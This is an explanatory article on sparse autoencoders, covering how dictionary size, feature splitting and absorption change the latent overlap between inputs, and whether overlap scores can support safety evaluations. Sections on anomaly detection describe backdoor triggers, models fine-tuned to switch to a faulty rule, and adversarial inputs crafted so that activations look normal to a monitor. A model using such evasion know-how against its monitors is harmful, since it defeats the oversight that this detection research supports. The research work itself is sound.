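# How dictionary size and feature splitting affect sparse autoencoder feature overlap between inputs

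## What does it mean for two inputs to share sparse autoencoder features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of active units. People can describe many of these units in words. For example, one fires on text about airports and another on text about musical instruments. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, use these lists to compare inputs. If two prompts activate many of the same units, they usually infer that the model handles the prompts similarly. This matters for safety evaluation because evaluators can't test every input and have to argue that good behaviour on the tested ones will carry over to the rest. But the list also depends on how many units the autoencoder has, and that number has ranged from a few hundred to more than a hundred thousand for a single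 layer of one model.

### From activation vectors to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state at a token is a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Individual entries in this vector seldom have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes such mixtures to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of neurons. This works because few features are present at once, so features whose directions are not at right angles seldom interfere with each other.

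An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector, and f(x) is a usually much longer vector with one entry for each unit of the SAE. The encoder multiplies x by a weight matrix and adds a bias to give each unit a raw score, called its pre-activation. The function σ then sets most of these scores to zero. Each column of W_dec is one unit's decoder direction, the vector that the unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of a few decoder directions, each scaled by its unit's entry in f(x), plus a constant vector.

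Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two main parts:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that use many units or large activations, and the coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a sparser code. Some designs add a term that revives units which have stopped firing. The loss does not depend on what the model later does with x. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the effects on the model's output can then serve as an independent check on the units found. It also means that training favours units that help reconstruct activations accurately with a small sparsity penalty, whether or not the model computes with anything that corresponds to them.

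SAE designs use different rules for which units fire. In a ReLU SAE, a unit fires whenever its pre-activation is positive, and a penalty on the sum of the activations keeps most of them at zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest pre-activations on each token, so exactly k units fire. During training, BatchTopK keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, with an average of k per token, so some tokens can use more units than others. After training, it uses one global threshold instead. In a JumpReLU SAE, each unit has its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it.

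These units are called latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, reserve "feature" for a concept that the model actually operates on, and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode one. A latent can fail to match a feature exactly. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. One latent with the automatically generated label "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, in Russian and in Serbian in Latin letters, but not on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic. If the model has a feature for Olympic athletes, this latent detects it imperfectly.

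An SAE's dictionary size, or width, is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number that fire on one token. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents and the same sparsity coefficient. L0 was 35.2 in the smallest and 43.9 in the largest. The number of latents that fire on a token therefore stays at about forty while the dictionary grows 128-fold, so the fraction that fires falls from one in 22 to about one in 2,240.

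### Active sets and Jaccard overlap

The active set of an input is the set of latents that fire on it at a given layer and token position. To compare inputs A and B, researchers commonly divide the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one. This is the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|

The overlap runs from 0, when the sets have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. For example, if latents 3, 17, 42, 88 and 105 fire on A, and latents 17, 42, 88, 210 and 341 fire on B, then three latents (17, 42 and 88) fire on both and seven fire on at least one, so the overlap is 3/7, or about 0.43. This is lower than the fraction of each input's latents that also fire on the other, which is 3/5. When both sets have k members and share c of them, as on any two tokens in a TopK SAE, the formula reduces to c/(2k − c).

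The numbers 17 and 42 are only positions in one SAE's dictionary. Latent 17 in another SAE is an unrelated unit, so overlap can't be computed between active sets from different SAEs. To get the score at a different width, both inputs have to be encoded with the other SAE and the shared latents counted again.

The three shared features in the example do not necessarily correspond to three shared concepts. If latents matched concepts, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should add latents for "yellow" and leave those for "shovel" in place. Bolik and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model. They built 200 noun phrases with up to five adjectives before each noun, and compared the latents active on the noun with and without the adjectives. Typically between 20% and 60% of the original latents dropped out, and more did so as adjectives were added. In a separate test, they compared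 category words with their members, such as "bird" with "penguin", and found that the overlap was essentially uncorrelated with human judgements of how typical the member is. It followed the similarity of the model's raw activation vectors more closely. This is acceptable for studying the model's processing rather than human concepts, but a latent missing from one of the two lists is poor evidence of a missing concept.

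### Why an evaluator compares inputs

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats a safety evaluation as an inference from a model's test performance to its behavior in conditions the test didn't cover. Large samples and representative inputs support part of that inference. The inference also requires some reason to think that a pass reflects a lasting property of the model and would not vanish with different test items.

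A model can reach the same output by different routes, so the output alone may not show why the model produced it. In an example from Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, an image classifier answers "airplane" in one case because of the airplane and in another because of a checkerboard pattern. The pattern triggers a hidden rule that an attacker planted in training. In their setup, a defender has a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally, and must decide whether the model's answer to each new input came from the same mechanisms as its answers on the trusted set.

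Comparing the sets of latents that two inputs activate seems like an easy way to decide whether a model processes them the same way. Suppose a model has refused a thousand harmful requests in testing. An evaluator finds that a new request activates nearly the same latents as the tested ones, and concludes that the same internal process handles it and that the model will refuse again. The overlap verdict is the step from the overlap score to "same processing" or "different processing". It requires a cut-off and a score that reflects something about the model.

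Some evidence suggests that internal patterns can support predictions of this kind. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted how models would generalise to unfamiliar ones in bracket-matching and English question-formation tasks. This evidence is correlational, and the patterns remained predictive even where causal analysis suggested that they worked against the behaviour.

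A direct test with SAE latents gave uneven results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They recorded which latents fired on a trusted set of easy, correctly answered questions, then counted how many other latents fired on each harder test question. This count is a one-sided relative of Jaccard overlap, since it ignores latents that fired on the trusted set but not on the test question. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing. With Llama 3.1 8B, the count reached 0.998 on addition problems, averaged over layers, but only 0.737 across all the datasets. On city populations and sentiment, where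 Llama had learned to switch rules, detectors of every kind averaged 0.49 and 0.53. So the absence of new latents was strong evidence of normal processing in arithmetic, but there is little sign that it would have been useful evidence on the other two tasks.

Keenan and colleagues avoid comparing activations because an adversary can craft inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while the activations look normal. Instead, they measure whether the model's losses on two inputs rise and fall together when its weights are changed slightly.

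### The choices behind a score

An overlap of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how it was computed, including at which layer. Karne compared 300 English sentences with Russian paraphrases at every layer of Gemma-3-27B, so each pair shared a meaning but not a language or alphabet. The overlap averaged 0.39 across layers and peaked at 0.57 in the lower middle of the network. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same sentences would count as "same processing" at the peak and "different processing" elsewhere. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for pairs of texts from the same subject area, with late layers more specific to the individual input.

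Each token in a text has its own active set. Karne used only the final token. Averaging over tokens gave scores that varied erratically between layers, and taking the maximum pushed scores close to 1.0, so neither method cleanly separated matched sentences from unrelated ones. Bolik and colleagues took the union of the active sets over all of a word's tokens, which makes sense for a word of two or three tokens but would produce very large sets for a paragraph. *Domain Restriction* pools the activations over the text and keeps the ten strongest latents, which fixes the size of every set in advance.

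Measuring overlap also requires deciding when a latent counts as active. In Karne's JumpReLU SAEs, the median active latent at one middle layer was at 1.67 times its threshold, but 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of their thresholds, so a slight change in the input could switch them off. In the shovel experiment, Bolik and colleagues found that among the lost latents that had been active on the phrase at an earlier layer, around 80% had a pre-activation close to zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. A yes-or-no count records such a latent as gone, although the underlying change may be small.

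One could soften this by weighting latents by their activation strength instead of just counting them, so that barely active latents matter less than dominant ones. This made almost no difference when Johnston and colleagues tried it. On Llama, a distance computed from activation strengths averaged 0.729, against 0.737 for the bare count. But they were testing anomaly detection against a trusted set, so the result may not hold for pairs of inputs.

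The baseline is the choice most often omitted. Unrelated inputs also share latents, some of which fire on many texts, and the number shared by chance depends on the dictionary. Karne paired the English sentences with unrelated Russian ones and got an average of 0.13, which makes 0.39 a clear signal. For two sets of 22 latents, about the number he found per text at a middle layer, 0.39 corresponds to twelve or thirteen shared latents and 0.13 to five. Without the unrelated pairs, a reader might have taken 0.39 as a sign that the model processes the two languages mostly separately.

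All of these choices come after choosing an SAE, and with it a dictionary size. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its methods identify the same mechanisms across runs and under small perturbations, since otherwise a finding may be noise. The same standard can be applied to dictionary size by checking whether a verdict of "same processing" reached at one size holds at another. A larger dictionary may replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, which is known as feature splitting. Two inputs that both activated the broad latent may then activate different narrow ones, so their overlap score can fall even though the model and the inputs have not changed.

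## What happens to the features when the dictionary is made larger?

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, in a very small transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer. They recorded the 512 neurons of its MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately, on eight billion tokens. They then trained a series of SAEs on the recordings, ranging from 512 latents, one for each neuron, to 131,072. Every SAE reconstructed activations from the same model, so the differences between their latents come from the size and training of the SAEs.

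### From one base64 latent to three

The clearest example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for it, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which together covered roughly the same tokens. One fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. This division probably comes from the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

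The third latent followed no obvious rule. The researchers first noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded the text around each latent's strongest activations. The third latent's examples contained stretches that decoded to ASCII, the standard code for plain English characters, and none of the top examples for the other two did. The third latent therefore responds to base64 strings that contain readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

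The decoder directions of the three latents are similar, so each adds nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. Their encoder weights differ more in direction, which helps the SAE select which of them to activate. A Jaccard score doesn't depend on decoder directions, so it treats the letter and digit latents as no more alike than a letter latent and an airport latent.

### Why the splits do not form a tree

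Small dictionaries tend to have latents that respond to a token in any context, or to a context whatever the token. In larger dictionaries, many latents respond to a particular token in a particular context, such as "the" in mathematical writing. In one of the larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

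This also explained some latents that had looked like bugs. Many small-dictionary latents fired on only one token, and seemingly on every instance of it, such as the "P" at the start of a word that the tokenizer had broken up. A model shouldn't need MLP neurons for that, since it can respond to a single token by simpler means. A larger dictionary had many "P" latents, each for a different context. The small SAE had too few latents to represent these contexts separately, so a single latent covered them all.

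Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one dictionary size both split and merged to form the latents at the next, so the links between them did not form a tree in which each narrow latent comes from a single broader one. They started with three latents from the 512 dictionary that fired in technical writing. They compared how strongly pairs of latents fired on the same tokens, and linked two latents when the similarity exceeded about 0.4. The larger dictionaries had latents for narrower subjects, such as abstract algebra and topology, or gravitation and field theory, and separate latents for "the" and "a".

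The cut-off of 0.4 was a compromise that kept the diagram readable, and a lower one would have added links and probably more apparent merging. Still, the finding rules out an easy repair for overlap scores, which would be to replace each narrow latent with its broad parent and recover the coarser description. That would work only if the splits formed a tree, with one parent for each narrow latent, but some have two.

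### Three dictionaries for a commercial model

Results from a one-layer model might not have held in larger ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had 1,048,576 (1M), 4,194,304 (4M) and 33,554,432 (34M) latents. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 latents fired per token.

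The later version of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), includes an example of splitting across all three dictionary sizes. The 1M dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the 4M has two, and the 34M has eleven. The researchers found this example by looking at latents with similar decoder directions. It shows that splitting happens in a large model, but not how common splitting is.

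Even narrow latents can fire on related concepts. One latent in the 34M dictionary fires most strongly almost exclusively on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also fires more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. Two inputs about different landmarks could therefore both activate it, one strongly and the other weakly, and it would be counted as shared if activation strength were ignored. A larger dictionary makes such sharing less reliable but does not necessarily eliminate it.

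The broad latents may not match broad features either. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an SAE with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its error by merging features that tend to occur together into one latent, which the review calls hedging. When such a latent splits, the larger dictionary may be separating features that the smaller one had wrongly merged.

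Larger dictionaries also contain some latents that do not come from splitting. For example, the 4M and 34M dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes that has no counterpart in the 1M dictionary. Even the 1M latents with the closest decoder directions seem unrelated to earthquakes.

### Which concepts get a latent

The researchers also tried to find out which concepts get a latent at a given dictionary size. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

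Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. Common elements almost always had one and rare ones usually did not, but larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts. Bricken and colleagues had also found rarer latents as their dictionaries grew. In Claude 3 Sonnet, as a rough rule, a concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents (those that fire at least occasionally). By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents to have an even chance of getting its own.

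A dictionary can have far fewer living latents than its nominal size. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. By this measure, about 2% of latents were dead in the 1M dictionary, 35% in the 4M and 65% in the 34M. The largest dictionary therefore had about 12 million living latents, only about 11 times as many as the smallest, although its nominal size is 32 times as large.

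Even 12 million latents left large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in the 34M dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. An SAE can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Two texts about the city could then share both latents, but each latent would also fire on other places.

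The number of living latents can also overstate the number of features an SAE has learned. Some features may vary along several dimensions at once, and an SAE can use many latents to cover the range of one such feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe a theoretical regime in which such features cause an SAE to learn far fewer features than it has latents. They discuss only tentatively whether real SAEs are in that regime.

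### Stitching two dictionaries together

Some latents in a larger dictionary refine what a smaller one already covers, while others cover something new. Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to tell them apart. Each active latent contributes separately to the reconstruction, so one can add a latent from a large SAE to a small one, or remove a latent, and measure the reconstruction error again without retraining.

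If adding a single latent from the large SAE to the small one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent has supplied information that the small SAE lacked. If the error rises, the small SAE probably had that information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

Testing every combination of latents this way would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues looked for a shortcut. They compared each latent's decoder direction in the large SAE with every decoder direction in the small one, using cosine similarity. This is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Latent i of the large SAE counts as novel if even its closest match falls below a threshold θ:

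max_j cos(w_i^large, w_j^small) < θ

Otherwise it counts as a reconstruction latent, one that mostly rebuilds what the small SAE already represents.

To choose θ, they added latents one at a time and measured how the error changed. In GPT-2 Small, latents with a closest match below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above it tended to increase it. In Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was about 0.4. A latent whose closest match is 0.5 would therefore be novel in GPT-2 Small but a reconstruction latent in Gemma 2 2B. The threshold is a convenient approximation to the error test, but researchers have to set it again for each model.

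Leask and colleagues give an example of each kind from the GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. One latent in the larger dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a latent in the smaller one, and both fire strongly on the same inputs. Another fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" latent is active, mean squared error rises from an average of 2.70 to 3.29 for the smaller SAE and from 2.23 to 2.52 for the larger, so the increase is about twice as large for the smaller SAE.

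Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) fell below the threshold. Adding all of these novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. The errors of the two original SAEs differ by 18%, so the novel latents alone account for about half of the improvement, although the stitched SAE also has more latents active at once.

The reconstruction latents have to replace small-dictionary latents, because adding them alongside would count the same information twice. Leask and colleagues linked a small-dictionary latent to a large-dictionary latent whenever their similarity exceeded the threshold, and then swapped whole connected groups. If one old latent has split into two, the swap removes it and adds both new ones. If one of the new latents is also linked to a second old latent, the group also includes that latent and everything linked to it.

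Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four doublings, each time adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Adding novel latents raised L0, and swapping lowered it on average, because the larger SAE needs fewer active latents for the same information. The effect of swapping on error is less clear, because they report that it improved reconstruction on average over the four doublings but that individual swaps generally made it worse. Almost every swap lowered L0, so the reliable benefit of swapping is fewer active latents.

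### The same number of active latents at every size

These two effects largely cancel out. The table covers all eight of Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries. The last column is the share of the model's prediction performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, where 0 is the performance with the activations set to zero and 1 is the performance with the activations unchanged.

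| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean squared error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

L0 rises over the first three doublings and then stays between 42 and 44. The error keeps falling, but each doubling tends to reduce it by less than the one before, from 18% for the first to 6% for the last. From 6,144 latents to 98,304, the error falls by 30% while the number of active latents hardly changes. The larger SAEs describe each token more accurately because they have more latents to choose from.

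L0 therefore barely helps detect that the latents used to measure overlap have changed. The 6,144 and 98,304 dictionaries have about the same number of active latents per input on average, but those latents may have quite different meanings.

### How many latents survive

Some of the differences between two dictionaries would appear even if they were the same size, because training starts from random weights. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, about 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7, compared with 57% when they matched the latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary against the 768-latent one. On these figures, most of the novel latents come from the change in size. However, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that identically trained SAEs learn different features.

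Another approach is to count how many of a small dictionary's latents remain in larger ones. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) does this for a model trained on molecules instead of ordinary text. At early layers, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's latents had a match above 0.9 in the larger one, but strict matches were less reliable deeper in the network.

 For the early layers, *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* concludes that the features are largely independent of dictionary size.

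*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports more mixed results. It counts a latent as persistent if it has a match of at least 0.7 in each of the larger dictionaries. 59% of latents persisted from a dictionary of 512, 73% from one of 4,096 and 49% from one of 32,768. These SAEs had 32 or 64 latents active per token. With starting dictionaries that had 128 active instead, the figures fell to 43%, 59% and 39%.

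They also matched the original dictionaries directly with their replacements, which are the same size but have a different number of active latents. At 4,096 latents, 72% had a match, almost the same as the 73% that persisted in larger dictionaries. Changing how many latents may fire can therefore replace about as much of a dictionary as enlarging it. If two SAEs differ in both size and number of active latents, comparing them can't show which difference caused a change in overlap.

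All of these counts compare decoder directions, while overlap depends on when latents fire. Latents with similar directions usually fire on similar inputs. Leask and colleagues found that, among GPT-2 latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5, decoder similarity explained 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents fired. But a latent can keep much the same direction and fire on fewer inputs, as the base64 latents did, and a matching method may still count it as a survivor.

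### Latents with more than one parent

The connected groups in the stitching experiments also included latents in the larger SAE that each closely matched several latents in the smaller one. Neither splitting nor new information explains this pattern, and Leask and colleagues interpret these latents as compositions. In their example, a small SAE might have six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, and would represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A larger SAE might have nine latents, one for each combination, and would activate only "blue square". The larger SAE activates fewer latents for each input but represents nothing that the smaller one missed.

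Enlarging a dictionary can split a broad latent into narrower ones, add latents for information that the smaller SAE missed, or combine several existing latents into one.

The similarity threshold does not always separate these cases. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and "blue square" is an equal mixture of the two. Its cosine similarity with each is 1/√2, about 0.707, which only just passes the GPT-2 threshold of 0.7. If "blue" contributes twice as much as "square", the similarities become 0.89 and 0.45. Only the similarity with "blue" then passes the threshold, so the latent looks like an ordinary split. An equal mixture of three such directions has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so the threshold would classify it as novel even though the smaller SAE has all three parts. The error test could still detect this mixture, because adding the latent to the smaller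 SAE would count those parts twice. Most of the GPT-2 latents below the threshold did reduce the error, so such mixtures are unlikely to make up most of the 657.

Sometimes more than one description fits a latent. For example, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing is both a narrower version of a latent for "the" and a combination of "the" with mathematics. Which description applies, and whether a latent counts as novel, depends on the latents in the smaller dictionary. The earthquake latents in the 34M dictionary are novel compared with the 1M dictionary, but not compared with the 4M dictionary, which already has earthquake latents.

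## Why does training for sparsity split features?

An SAE's training loss does not depend on how the model uses its activations, so replacing a general latent with more specific ones can lower the loss even if the model has a single general feature. Some of the changes between small and large dictionaries therefore come from the loss and would appear however the model used the feature.

### One active latent instead of two

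Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short", each with its own direction. The "short" feature never occurs without the "starts with S" feature. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each feature, so only the "starts with S" latent fires on "snake", and both fire on "short".

Another dictionary can reconstruct the same inputs just as accurately with fewer active latents. The decoder direction of its "short" latent is the sum of the "short" and "starts with S" feature directions, so this latent can reconstruct "short" by itself. The "starts with S" latent must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include the S direction twice. A negative encoder weight on the "short" direction keeps it inactive there but still lets it fire on "snake" and "seven". As a result, "short" activates one latent instead of two.

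Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general direction. They prove that it lowers the loss in a simple case. Let g be the general direction and s the specific one, at right angles and each of length 1. A number δ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full:

General latent: encoder g − δs, decoder g

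Specific latent: encoder s, decoder s + δg

On "short" the activation vector is g + s. The general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)g + s + δg, which equals g + s for every δ. The reconstruction error is therefore always zero. The sum of the activations, which the sparsity penalty of a ReLU SAE is based on, is 2 − δ on "short" and 1 on other S words. Its average over all inputs is

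p_both (2 − δ) + p_general

where p_both is the probability that both features are present and p_general the probability that only the general one is. If these are 0.05 and 0.20, the average falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

In this proof, the absorbing latent has a decoder direction of length √2. In SAEs that fix every decoder direction at length 1, the latent must fire at about 1.41 to add the same vector. That is still less than 2, so absorption still lowers the penalty, but by a smaller amount.

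Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four latents on artificial activations built from four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. So absorption can occur even when there are enough latents for every feature.

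It can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied slightly, its latent still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. The general latent stopped firing when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it has a fixed number of active latents. Absorption frees one of them to reduce the error elsewhere, and Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small BatchTopK SAE. *C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to objectives that score each sample separately. Such an objective depends on how many latents fire on "short", but not on whether the same latent represents S on both "short" and "snake".

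### Missing words in the first-letter task

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting and absorption by the sets of inputs on which latents fire. In a clean split, several narrow latents divide up the broad latent's inputs, with almost no overlap and almost nothing left out. In absorption, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs from a more specific concept that falls under its own.

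Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a task with known answers. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at the new words. A linear probe is a classifier that assigns one weight to each entry of the vector. They then searched SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, for the latent that best matched each probe. These dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and in all of them the matching latents classified first letters worse than the probes did.

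One SAE at layer 3 shows why training for sparsity splits features. Its latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It has an F1 score of 0.81, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it catches. But it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

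The model depends on that contribution. When the researchers set latent 1085 to zero, the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average wrong letter, fell by more than 6. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. Zeroing latent 1085 had no significant effect once they had removed the S direction from it. Someone who read only the latents' labels would conclude that nothing in the SAE represented the first letter of "short".

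Chanin and colleagues don't count every split as absorption. For example, one SAE has separate latents for capital L and lower-case l, which together still cover the words that start with L. To find such groups, they trained classifiers on a growing number of latents and counted a latent as part of a split if adding it raised F1 by more than 0.03. They then collected the words that the linear probe classified correctly but that did not activate any latent in the group. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

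*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the highest average absorption rates were about 0.35. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with lower L0. Width probably has this effect because a larger dictionary has more latents for single words, and each of these can absorb a letter feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs and SAEs for two other small models.

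Changing L0 did not remove the problem. At low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. The best average F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 differed between letters. A rare letter such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

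The rates may be too low, because the method misses words where several latents absorb the letter together and words where the general latent still fires weakly. They may also be too high, because the researchers set the thresholds by hand and, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, did not estimate the method's false positive rate. The tests cover only first letters, and only layers before the model moves the letter information to another token. The probes show that the letter can be read from the activations, but not that the model represents "starts with S" as a single unit.

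### Why an optimal dictionary splits hierarchies

The proof in *A is for Absorption* only compares dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't show whether the best possible dictionary would absorb. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. It studies dictionary learning, an idealised SAE without an encoder, in which the optimisation chooses each token's activations directly. Activations can't be negative, every decoder direction has length 1, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations.

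Suppose a dictionary has one latent for dogs and another for Labradors. We subtract the average from the Labrador latent's activations and rescale them so that "off" becomes −1. If θ is the angle between the two decoder directions, the condition requires −cos θ to lie within the range of values that the Labrador latent takes while the dog latent is off. The Labrador latent is always off when the dog latent is off, so that range is the single value −1, and cos θ must be 1. The two latents can therefore both belong to an optimal dictionary only if they have the same direction.

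Adding a small fraction ε of the dog direction to the Labrador direction lowers the sum of the activations without changing the reconstruction. For each unit of Labrador activation, the dog latent's activation can fall by ε. The Labrador latent's activation must rise by about ε cos θ, because its new direction is scaled back to length 1. The sum therefore falls by about ε(1 − cos θ). This is possible because the dog latent is always on when the Labrador latent is. If it were sometimes off, its activation would have to become negative on those inputs.

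Training can resolve the unstable arrangement in two ways. It can split the dog latent into a latent for each breed. These latents are mutually exclusive, and Dorrell shows that such sets easily satisfy the condition. Alternatively, it can keep a dog latent that does not activate on Labradors, so that the latent effectively means "any dog other than a Labrador". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting with a leftover category.

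The same incentive favors splitting features more finely than by breed. If two latents with different directions fire on one token, a single latent pointing along their combined contribution can replace them at a lower penalty, because the sum of the two vectors is shorter than their total length. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can have one for every data point. It needs fewer only when several points lie in the same direction from the constant vector in the reconstruction, or when some lie so close to that vector that they need no latent.

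*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a simulation by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two clusters, so there were two features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. The extra latents did not correspond to any finer categories in the process that generated the data.

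Dorrell also tested the condition on a trained SAE from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. He checked about 14 million pairs drawn from 3,700 sufficiently active latents and found no violations on text like the SAE's training data. Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a latent for words like "as" was. The split between latents thus depends on which features occur together in the training text, and it can fail on other text.

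A split is therefore weak evidence about which features a model has. In Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionary, a single base64 latent became three. Dorrell argues that such splits probably don't show that the model lacks a general feature, since dictionary learning would split the hierarchy even if the model represented it. Splits are also weak evidence that the model has a separate feature for each narrow latent. The letters and digits in base64 do produce different activations, or the SAE could not separate them, but the model may not use the difference. In GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues found a two-valued feature spread over at least ten latents, most of which fired on separate small groups of prompts with no obvious meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no study showing that those latents had distinct causal roles.

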